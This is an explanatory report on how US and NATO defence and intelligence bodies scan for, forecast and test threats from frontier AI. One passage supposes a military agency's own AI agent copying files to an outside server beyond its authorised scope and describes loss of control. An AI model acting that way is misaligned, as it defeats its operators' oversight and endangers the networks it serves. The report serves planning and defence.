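# How military and national-security bodies scan for and plan around threats from frontier AI

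## Frontier AI and the defence bodies that plan for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, which include Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, summarising reports or answering a question about tax. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and the committees that advise them now try to predict what the next models will be able to do and who will have them, and to plan a response in time. The United States publishes more about this work than any other country, so most of the public evidence is American.

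### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A system would be a candidate if it could draft a legal brief, debug a radar's software and plan a fuel convoy, each about as well as someone who does it for a living. Definitions differ on how many tasks a system must do and how well, and the US statute that uses the term does not define it. AGI is a disputed threshold, whereas there is always some model at the frontier.

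The kinds of study that planners carry out are easiest to tell apart with a single example. Suppose that AI models are getting better at finding flaws in software. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter to an organisation in later years. An analyst might notice that each new model needs less human help to find a flaw, and report this well before anyone has built an attack that uses the ability. Net assessment is a long-range comparison of one's own military position with a rival's, including trends and asymmetries. Here an analyst might compare American and Chinese cyber forces over ten years and conclude that the side with the better models also has more old software to protect. A threat assessment is a narrower judgement of who or what could do harm, by what means and how likely it is, such as whether a particular criminal gang could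 use such a model to shut a port this winter.

Officials also differ on what the danger is. Under an adversary framing, the main danger is that a hostile state or group may gain, steal or use advanced AI first. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of 2025 begins with the claim that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Under a safety framing, the main danger is that advanced AI may fail, be misused or escape control, whoever owns it. President Biden's executive order of 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, put safe and secure AI first among eight principles and called for standardised evaluations to achieve this. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, as the law firm Wiley recorded in *Trump Administration Issues New AI Executive Order* (2025).

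The Trump administration has used both safety and competition framings, though. In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the accord commits the companies to controls that keep their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, which is a safety framing. Within a week, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, emphasized competition instead, telling an interviewer that "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

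### A technology that planners do not own

A defence ministry is one customer among many for frontier AI, and it may learn what a model can do only shortly before the public does. With a new missile, by contrast, the ministry writes the requirement, pays for the development and sees the design before anyone else. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to show the government their advanced models before release. The signed version asks for a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. The arrangement is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

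AI also changes faster than the military plans. Companies release better models within months of the last ones, while the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) starts preparing each budget about two years before it spends the money and keeps ships and aircraft for decades. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* mentions that the Navy has asked for ideas on using AI to lay out the systems inside its SSN(X) attack submarine. Any model used for that work will almost certainly be obsolete before the submarine sails.

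For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, the first time it had given them a dedicated budget heading. The heading covers drones, autonomous ground vehicles, vessels, underwater systems and supporting software. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that $200 million of the request, about 1.5 per cent, was specifically for AI and automation, so the $13.4 billion figure greatly overstates spending on frontier AI.

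The last difficulty is that the same product can be both civilian and military. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* describes how Gemini and Grok run America.gov, a federal website that answers questions about public services. A model that finds a software flaw for the owner to repair will also find it for an intruder. An analyst doing net assessment can roughly count a rival's missiles from satellite pictures of silos and factories, but such pictures don't show what the rival's staff officers do with a commercial chatbot.

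Frontier AI is unusual because it combines all of these features, and its own makers cannot fully predict its next capabilities. Each feature has appeared before in other technologies. For example, armed forces have long bought commercial computer chips and satellite links that they did not design.

### Adopting, defending and preparing

"Military AI" is a loose phrase, and it covers three jobs that call for different skills. People confuse them often.

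The Pentagon has adopted AI tools for its own forces. Its flagship is the Maven Smart System, which *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a Palantir platform that supports command and control and combines intelligence from many sources. Staff can also use generative models through GenAI.mil, a hub that opened in December 2025. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that the hub had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

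Defending against an opponent's AI means protecting networks and forces from what other people do with it. The order of June 2026 is mostly about this kind of defence. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, the Pentagon's information systems and civilian government networks.

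Preparing for AI that behaves in ways nobody intended differs from the other kinds of preparation because the threat can arise without an enemy. It may come from an organisation's own system, lawfully bought and properly installed. In the extreme case, called loss of control, the system acts outside its authorised scope and its operators cannot readily stop or correct it.

An AI agent on a military logistics network might start copying files to an outside server. If a foreign service planted it, the defenders will want to block it, trace it and perhaps retaliate in kind. If it is the Pentagon's own agent and has found an unforeseen way to finish its task, the people in charge have to shut it down and work out why it did that. Until they know, every other copy of the same model is suspect. In that case, a team that has prepared only for foreign attack could lose days looking for a culprit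 abroad, or wrongly accuse a foreign service.

The people responsible for adoption can count 1.7 million users as a success, but those defending the network also have to consider that an intruder might exploit any of those accounts, and that any of the 100,000 agents might go wrong even without an intruder. A budget line or organisation chart marked "AI" does not show whether the money or staff serve adoption or defence.

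### Who reports to whom

The secretary heads the Pentagon, and the deputy secretary manages it day to day. Below the deputy are several under secretaries. One of them, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, oversees the Pentagon's central AI office. Cameron Stanley has headed that office since January 2026. He came from Amazon Web Services and had earlier led Project Maven, which the Maven Smart System grew out of.

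That office began as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in late 2021 by merging several separate bodies. MeriTalk lists these as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the Office of the Chief Data Officer and two programmes, Maven and the data platform Advana. The CDAO became fully operational in 2022, and its chief at first reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it under research and engineering. A defence official told MeriTalk that the move would create "a powerful innovation engine" and add no layers of review. But the AI chief now reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary, who is much better placed to settle disputes involving several armed services.

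Many senior leaders and technical staff have also left since the start of the second Trump administration, according to MeriTalk. Stanley's predecessor, Douglas Matty, left to work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme. Turnover matters more for foresight than for buying software, because a forecast made in 2022 is only useful if someone is still there in 2026 to check it.

The intelligence agencies are partly outside this chain. The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Clayton, who has held the post since August 2026, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a new group for coordinating federal AI policy. Several of the largest agencies, including the National Security Agency, are also part of the Pentagon, so they answer to both the Pentagon and the Director. The agencies exist mainly to watch foreigners,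 and US law restricts what they may collect on Americans. Many of the leading AI developers are American companies, so the agencies ordinarily can't use their best surveillance tools on them as they could on a laboratory in Beijing.

Congress funds defence and writes the laws that govern it. It sets defence policy mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual statute that also creates many committees and reporting duties. One of these committees is the AI Futures Steering Committee, the Pentagon's group on advanced AI. A president can order officials to write "Department of War", but only Congress can change the department's legal name, by statute.

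### The "super intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." The order's stated reason, quoted in DNA India's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, is that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate pieces of human intelligence.

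The executive order does not limit the new term "super intelligence" to frontier systems. For now, it has the same legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" had. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people define. A program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes fits this definition. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean hypothetical future systems far beyond human ability.

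The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). In the announcement, which Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reproduces closely, Stanley spoke of having "moved beyond experimental prototypes". The announcement also said that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. The office's job is still adoption, described as putting SI tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale". According to The Vanguard USA, the Marine Corps had already told its personnel in October that the name change does not affect rules on security, acquisition and responsible use. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

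The change matters for planning around advanced AI, which depends on distinguishing ordinary software, frontier models and anything beyond human ability. Federal writers now use "superintelligence", the usual word for the last of these, for all three. For most other purposes this is a nuisance at worst, because a reader who knows the definition can translate. In a federal report from early 2026, the sentence "China is investing heavily in super intelligence" would have been an alarming claim about Chinese ambitions, but in one from November it may mean that China is buying software. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed to ban superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as one type of AI. Under the definition that federal agencies now use, that headline would describe a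 ban that also covers the brake-predicting program.

The order also makes it harder to search for documents, which is much of the work of horizon scanning. New documents use "super intelligence", but agencies need not revise older regulations, contracts or reports, and statutes keep the old term. A search for "artificial intelligence" therefore misses new material, as National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* points out for companies that track federal policy. A search for "super intelligence" returns documents on everything from chatbots to truck maintenance. Anyone counting mentions over time will also find a jump in the autumn of 2026 that reflects no change in the technology.

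The confusion may not last in this form, because a narrower definition of super intelligence could restore the distinction. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a statutory definition. Arnold & Porter point out that nothing obliges the White House to publish the proposal, and that only Congress can enact it. Trump seems more interested in spreading the term than in narrowing it. At the end of November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

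After the label changed, the Pentagon office's new website identified fewer of its officials than the old one had. By late November, Vincent found, its leadership page listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told her that the director of the Maven Smart System had left that post and that several other senior roles were empty. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was running the programme.

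## How defence organisations scan for advances in AI

Defence organisations seldom explain how they search for new technology, because doing so would also show rivals where they aren't looking. NATO explains more than most. Its Science and Technology Organization (STO) draws on a network of about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts, and publishes a long-range report on technology every few years. *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023) describes its method in enough detail to follow it from the first question to the final rating.

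### From a question to a briefing

Analysts first have to choose a specific question, such as "Within five years, could a small criminal group use a commercial model to take over a port's control systems without an expert's help?" Specifying the actor, the act and the time frame lets them tell which evidence is relevant. A question like "Will AI change warfare?" is too vague to guide the search.

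The NATO team asked which technologies might enhance or threaten Alliance operations over the next twenty years. Politicians had already decided part of the answer. Defence ministers approved a list of seven technologies in October 2019, national leaders added two at the 2022 Madrid summit, and the STO added one more. AI was therefore one of ten headings in the scan, at the same level as hypersonics and new materials.

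The next step is to collect signals, of which scientific papers are the easiest to count. Bibliometrics analyses papers in bulk to show who writes on a subject, with whom, and how often others cite the work. NATO has built a tool for this called STEAM, which draws on more than seven million documents and 200 million abstracts. In 2023 it covered only work in English and no patents, and Reding and colleagues called its results "more indicative than definitive".

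Counts of published papers miss much of the work on frontier AI because the companies with the best models publish little about how they train them. The counts mostly reflect university research. A drop in publications can also mean that research has become secret, but a tool that counts papers would record it as a decline in the field. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that research on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, guessed that it had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a Soviet bomb.

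Different counts can also favour different countries. In NATO STO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, figures for 2019 to 2023 show China overtaking the United States in highly cited papers in all five AI fields where the United States had led. American institutions still employed more of the top researchers in those fields.

Other signals have their own delays and blind spots. Patent offices usually publish an application eighteen months after the inventor files it, and a frontier company may have replaced its model several times by then. Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is harder to hide, because a large data centre needs land, chips and a great deal of electricity. But it only indicates who could train a bigger model, not what that model will be able to do. Job adverts can give an earlier hint, since a company that starts hiring virologists, for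 example, probably expects its models to matter in virology. A foreign army's tenders show what it wants and doesn't yet have. Secret intelligence can fill gaps about a laboratory abroad, but US agencies can't freely spy on the American companies that lead the field.

Most of the incoming material is noise, so an analyst has to discard duplicates, trace several articles back to one press release, and decide whether a result is new or only newly reported. STO panels write up what remains on Technology Watch Cards, short notes on how mature a technology is and what it could do for the Alliance or its opponents. The 2023 report drew on almost a hundred cards. If a subject needs more study, the STO can run a two-to-six-month study called a von Kármán Horizon Scan, and it has done one on AI. Guarguaglini's *NATO Launches Strategic AI Initiative for Horizon scanning* describes a workshop in The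 Hague that opened a NATO scan of AI's military implications.

A filter strict enough to keep the amount of material manageable will miss some developments. NATO tried a partial remedy in February 2021, in an online exercise with more than 200 participants. The organisers supplied 27 cards describing known technologies and let players add their own cards for "weak signals", meaning early, ambiguous hints of something the supplied cards didn't cover.

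### Asking the experts

Someone must still judge what the remaining signals mean, and the Delphi survey, which RAND developed for the US Air Force in the 1950s, is the classic way to pool expert opinion. A moderator puts the same questions to each panel member separately, then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The members revise their answers, and the moderator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity is important in a military setting because a major may be reluctant to contradict a general. However, members may converge because they are tired of disagreeing. They can also agree on a wrong forecast if they lack the relevant expertise, for example if radar engineers are asked when a language model will arrive.

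NATO's survey for the 2023 report was simpler than a Delphi. It ran once, from early September to early November 2022, and about 8 per cent of the network replied, which Reding and colleagues considered average for a survey of its kind. That is still only about 400 people for ten families of technology, and each person answered just for the ones they knew. Reding and colleagues fairly describe the result as the wisdom of the crowd, but in a single round respondents can't read a better-informed colleague's reasons and reconsider their answers.

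Unlike both kinds of survey, a forecasting tournament scores its participants' answers. The organisers ask questions that will have a definite answer by a definite date, and forecasters reply with probabilities. Under the usual rule, the Brier score, the organisers square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gave an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who answers 50 per cent to everything gets 0.25 each time. Over hundreds of questions, forecasters who know the subject score better than those who only sound knowledgeable.

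The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the best-known forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. A university team, the Good Judgment Project, won by finding unusually accurate forecasters and combining their answers. The method works best on questions that resolve within a year or so. Nobody can score a forecast about 2043 until that year, so tournaments mostly help long-range scanners choose whom to ask.

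### Ratings, and the people who have to use them

Wilton Park, a British government body that hosts policy conferences, says the scientist's job in this work is to give a best estimate of when each capability will mature. NATO uses three ratings to make this estimate.

The first is the technology readiness level, a nine-step scale that NASA devised. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 4, a component works in the laboratory; at level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions; and at level 9, the finished system has worked in operational use. The version in the 2023 report still defines level 7 as a demonstration "in a space environment".

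The second rating is for impact. An improvement of 10 to 50 per cent in a measure such as speed, range or accuracy counts as moderate, and 50 to 100 per cent as high. A larger improvement counts as revolutionary, and so does a capability previously thought impractical. Reding and colleagues concede that this is "somewhat subjective and imprecise". The third rating, the horizon, is the period in which the experts expect the technology to mature.

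There is no rating for likelihood, which is a serious omission for AI. "2035 or later" might mean that the experts are sure nothing will happen before 2035, or that they see a one-in-five chance of 2027 but think a later date more likely. A planner should treat these two cases very differently, but can't tell from the date which one applies.

Planners also work to much shorter timescales than scanners. Most of the capability targets NATO sets for its members fall within six years, according to a discussion group whose conclusions Wilton Park published. The group chose 2035 as a sensible limit for technology forecasts because the next planning cycle assigns its targets six years earlier, in 2029. A technology that the scientists expect in "2035 or later" is therefore at or beyond the limit of what planners consider.

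Indicators and warnings are one way to plan for a threat without predicting its date. Analysts agree in advance on a list of signs they would expect to see before the feared event, and set a threshold and a response for each. During the Cold War, such a list might have included cancelled military leave and ammunition leaving its depots. For AI, it might include a model finding and exploiting a flaw in port software without human help, and the response might be to replace that software sooner. Planners can adopt this method without believing any forecast about 2035, but it depends on choosing indicators that analysts will still be able to observe when they need them.

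### What NATO and Britain have published

Reding and colleagues divided AI into four areas and rated each for 2023 to 2043. One area, counter-AI, covers measures to detect, defend against or disrupt an opponent's use of AI.

| Area of AI | Horizon | Readiness level | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2025–2030 | 5–6 | High |
| Counter-AI | 2030–2035 | 3–4 | Revolutionary |
| Advanced AI | 2035 or later | 3–4 | Revolutionary |
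| Human-machine symbiosis | 2035 or later | 3–4 | Revolutionary |

The date for applications looks about right. The row for advanced AI has held up badly, partly because of unlucky timing. The survey closed a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and NATO (2023) launched the report on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The AI chapter also raises the possibility of an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, in five to ten years, and this may still happen.

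Bad luck is only part of the explanation, because the report's "advanced AI" category is also too broad for a single readiness level. Its research topics run from linear regression, which statisticians have used since the nineteenth century, to transformers, the design behind today's frontier models. Transformers appear last in a bracketed list, under an older type of neural network. Yet many of the report's own illustrations came from Stable Diffusion, a generative model that anyone could download at the time. The forecast can't be checked either, because the same row supports both a defender who says that truly advanced AI has yet to arrive and a critic who says that it arrived the same month as the report.

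AGI appears in the 2023 report as a "conjecture card", a short vignette for starting discussions or for use in a game. Its full text is "General AI has been achieved, with AI surpassing the capabilities of humanity." Cards on vehicle routing and automatic translation appear on the same page.

In the next edition, published in April 2025, the STO replaced the ten technologies with six "macro trends", one of which is a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. It rated each trend from 0 to 10 for its impact on NATO and by its time to maturity. The evidence came from several surveys of the network, two workshops in 2024, the watch cards, and open sources that staff analysed partly with AI tools. The recommendations are in a classified second volume. On AI's effects on research, the STO writes that "If Artificial General Intelligence is developed, its effects will be even more revolutionary"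 than those of generative AI. It gives no date in that sentence, though the same chapter cites an expert estimate of 2029 for reliable quantum computing.

Broad trends suit the senior leaders the STO had in mind, but they are harder to check than the forecast timings in the 2023 table. In 2030, readers will be able to tell whether counter-AI matured on schedule, but it will be hard to tell whether a race for superiority went as expected.

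The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* looks further ahead, to 2055, and identifies six drivers of change, 22 trends and five scenarios for the future world order. The Ministry's in-house think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, led the work. UK Defence Journal (2024) gives its length as 456 pages and highlights a scenario in which Russia wins the war in Ukraine and China leads a new order. In one of the trends, the Ministry expects societies and economies to become increasingly automated and dependent on AI. That heading doesn't indicate how fast the change will happen, and it would be equally true whether AGI arrived by 2030 or still hadn't arrived by 2055. The document is meant to test planners' assumptions, and the Ministry adds that its findings aren't official policy.

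The British government has since found that it needs a shorter-term view. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes a civilian exercise that looks only as far as 2030, with scenarios ranging from a "slow burn" to take-off. Officials hope all departments will use the scenarios as a shared baseline.

Researchers outside government have addressed AGI more directly. RAND Europe (2025), working with the Centre for Future Generations, asked how soon AGI might emerge, how it could reshape geopolitics and whether Europe is ready. It drew on measured trends in model capabilities and on surveys of experts. The study came eight months after NATO's conditional sentence, but it was probably more direct because its question was narrower rather than because of new evidence, since NATO's scientists also had to cover biotechnology, space and climate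 in the same volume.

### What the United States closed in 2025

The American counterpart to these reports was *Global Trends*, which a small unit called the Strategic Futures Group prepared every four years. The group belonged to the National Intelligence Council, the part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that writes assessments for the whole intelligence community. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, abolished the group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says that the group neglected its purpose and pushed a partisan agenda, and that a draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards of analysis. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials instead pointed to the report's content on climate change, which was awkward for an administration that favours fossil fuels. Outsiders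 can't settle which account is right without the draft.

The closure was part of a larger cut. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and about 1,500 by mid-August, and would end up with about 1,300. That is a reduction of roughly 35 per cent from February. ODNI (2025) announced a reduction of more than 40 per cent, and the fact sheet gives a figure of nearly 50 per cent.

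IARPA survived, but Gabbard directed it to invest in solutions to "near-term gaps" instead of long-term concepts that might never prove relevant. The forecasting tournament had ended a decade earlier, as had SciCast, an IARPA-funded project that asked the public to forecast developments in science and technology. Another IARPA programme, FUSE, had tried to detect emerging fields automatically from papers and patents. The order cancelled no well-known forecasting project, but it made a successor to any of them harder to justify, because a better way of forecasting technology takes years to prove and so can't fill a near-term gap.

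On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range assessment, which dated from 1973. His memo also told the deputy secretary to produce a plan within 30 days for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025). It is unclear whether it has reopened.

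Republican critics had wanted to close the Office of Net Assessment for some time. They accused it of paying for projects unrelated to its mission and linked it to the investigation of Trump's ties with Russia. Fox News reported that Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed a saving of more than $20 million a year. Supporters thought the money was well spent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, said the office, with a dozen or so staff, had foreseen the return of great-power rivalry and China's military challenge decades ahead. In Singapore, RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) argued that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and raise the risk of misjudging China.

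Within about five months, the government closed two units whose job was to look beyond the next budget and told a third to focus on the near term. Closing the net assessment office saved about a tenth of what the Pentagon requested for AI and automation software for 2026. The loss is easy to exaggerate, because neither of the closed units specialised in AI and other parts of the National Intelligence Council still watch cyber threats and weapons proliferation, where a dangerous model would probably show up first.

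### Readiness levels and general-purpose models

The remaining offices have to rate what they find on some scale, usually readiness levels. These suit a missile well because engineers know what it is for, and it reaches each higher level by working under harder conditions than before.

A general-purpose model has no single level because it can be used for many tasks. The same model might be at level 9 for summarising reports, level 6 for finding flaws in software and level 3 for planning an amphibious landing. Averaging these levels would hide the differences between tasks.

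The levels also assume that a technology matures in sequence. A new radar spends years going from a laboratory component to a prototype to a trial at sea, so an analyst can anticipate each stage. But a model's abilities may first appear in the finished product. For example, a company may train a model to write better code, and users may discover after its release that it is also good at breaking into computer systems. An analyst watching for that ability at levels 3, 4 and 5 would not see it, because it never passed through them. A model can also lose abilities when the company updates it, so a task that worked in March may fail in April.

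The readiness scale is also a poor measure of threat, because it classes a tool that usually fails as an unfinished prototype, even when an attacker could already use it. A navy wants a tool that works nearly every time, but a criminal gang with a thousand targets may be satisfied with one that fails 95% of the time, because that still allows fifty break-ins.

Reding and colleagues saw part of the problem. They note that each technology combines elements at different stages, so they split the ten headings into smaller areas and accept that the ratings will be fuzzy. They also mention separate readiness scales for algorithms and for machine learning. The original scale is still useful for adoption, because level 6 describes exactly what an officer should check before approving a model for a ship's combat system. For foresight, a better unit would be a particular model's success rate on a particular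 kind of task at a stated date. Several research groups publish roughly this sort of measurement.

### The time horizon as a warning indicator

One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives each model a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

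In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days across all models since 2019, and every 89 days across those since 2024.

Suppose that a scanner wants to know when models will reach 40 hours, a working week. That might be the point at which a small group could hand over a long project and come back for the result. If the horizon now is H₀, the target is H and the doubling time is d, the wait is

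t = d × log₂(H / H₀)

A 40-hour horizon is 2,400 minutes, which is 11.2 times GPT-5's horizon, or about 3.5 doublings. The estimated doubling time depends on which past models are included. If it is 89 days, models would reach 40 hours in June 2026, 310 days after GPT-5's August 2025 release. If it is 196 days, they would take 684 days and reach it in June 2027.

The difference between the two dates may not matter much to a planner, because both fall within the Pentagon's two-year budget lead time. If replacing vulnerable software needs new money, the time to ask for it was August 2025 on either estimate. Measurement errors matter even less. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent, but on a curve that doubles every 89 days, that delays the date by only about a month.

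The implications of a 40-hour horizon for a real port are much less certain. By definition, the model fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. The test tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, and no defender is trying to stop the model. A scanner who reads "40 hours" as "can run a week-long intrusion" is making a second forecast without any data to support it.

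In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. When a model solves nearly everything in the set, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and one lucky run can shift it by hours.

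If three later models had true horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours, the record would list all three as "at least 16 hours". An analyst who plotted those entries would see a flat line and might report that progress had stalled, even though the horizon had quadrupled. A warning threshold of 40 hours would never be triggered, because the test can't reliably measure a horizon that long. The analyst could extend the earlier trend past 16 hours, and the forecast might be right, but it would have no observations to support it beyond that point.

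Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they would take much more expert time. Having five skilled people each do a 40-hour task takes 200 hours, and thirty such tasks would take 6,000, while the models go on improving. A precaution that takes less work is to set the threshold well below the ceiling, say at eight hours, and track the share of long tasks that no model has solved. When that share nears zero, the scanner should switch to another measure. Government testers who get a model before its release can write harder tasks of their own.

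## How security agencies test frontier models

Testers can give a model a task, watch each step and count how often it succeeds, whereas analysts who scan for new technology rely on what other people have written, bought or built. Testing therefore produces a dated success rate, which a readiness level lacks. If the company provides the model before release, testers may also find an unplanned ability while there is still time to fix software that the ability could be used to attack.

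Testers can only examine models they can access. Planners still depend on scanning and espionage to learn about models that foreign laboratories keep private.

### From access to a threat judgement

A testing agency first needs access to the model, which can take several forms. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) distinguishes between using a model through a service that the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, and receiving it for security tests of classified networks. The type of access affects what testers can ask, because a company that runs the service may be able to read their questions, and a well-informed question about a weapon can reveal a secret even if the model gets the answer wrong.

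The testers then choose tasks. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a standardised test for AI models. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, built with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts compiled its 600 questions and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning a good answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally got half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. The developers withhold the test data because a model trained on the questions could score well from memory.

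Because a written test measures only what a model knows, testers find out what it can do by giving it tools and a simulated environment and having it complete a job with many steps. They have to check the record of those steps as well as the result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher interviewed for Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gave the example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake in the process.

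Ideally, testers run the model both with and without its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards off and 2 per cent with them on. The lower figure is relevant to casual misuse by teenagers, but a planner worried about a foreign intelligence service should use the higher one, because a service that steals the model can remove the safeguards. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. The DualChem results suggest that ordinary safeguards can also be inconsistent. Models that recognised a question as dual-use still answered it in most cases, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

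Testers also need to compare a model's score with human performance. They can measure how long an expert would take to do the same task, or they can measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. To measure uplift, testers can give the same job to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only a search engine. If 25 per cent of the first group succeed and 10 per cent of the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points. These trials need many volunteers, and for biological weapons the testers have to substitute a harmless task that they hope is equally hard. The methods are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on draft guidance as recently as 24 November.

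Planners can't judge a threat from a model's test score alone. To assess whether a criminal gang could use the model to shut a port, they also need to know whether the gang can get the model, whether it can get into the port's network, and whether the port's defences resemble those in the test. The company's release plans can help show whether the gang will have access to the model, police and intelligence reports whether it can enter the network, and the port's own engineers how the defences compare. A model that scores very well but is available to only fifty trusted companies is a small threat at first, but the threat may become large within a year, when somebody releases a cheaper model with the same ability.

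### Who tests what

CAISI is the main civilian tester in the United States. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and has officially been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since the autumn. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release, including in classified environments. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

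A standards agency employs few people who can tell whether an answer about a nerve agent is correct, so CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The taskforce brings in specialists from other departments to join evaluations and comment on them. When it began in November 2024, its members included the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

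US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, so an AI company can't easily check whether its model's answers on the subject are correct. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, can check them. Since 2024 it has worked with Anthropic to test whether the company's Claude models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. In August 2025 the two announced a filter that distinguishes worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones on topics such as power stations or medicine. The NNSA doesn't publish its test results, so outsiders can't judge how much danger it found in the models.

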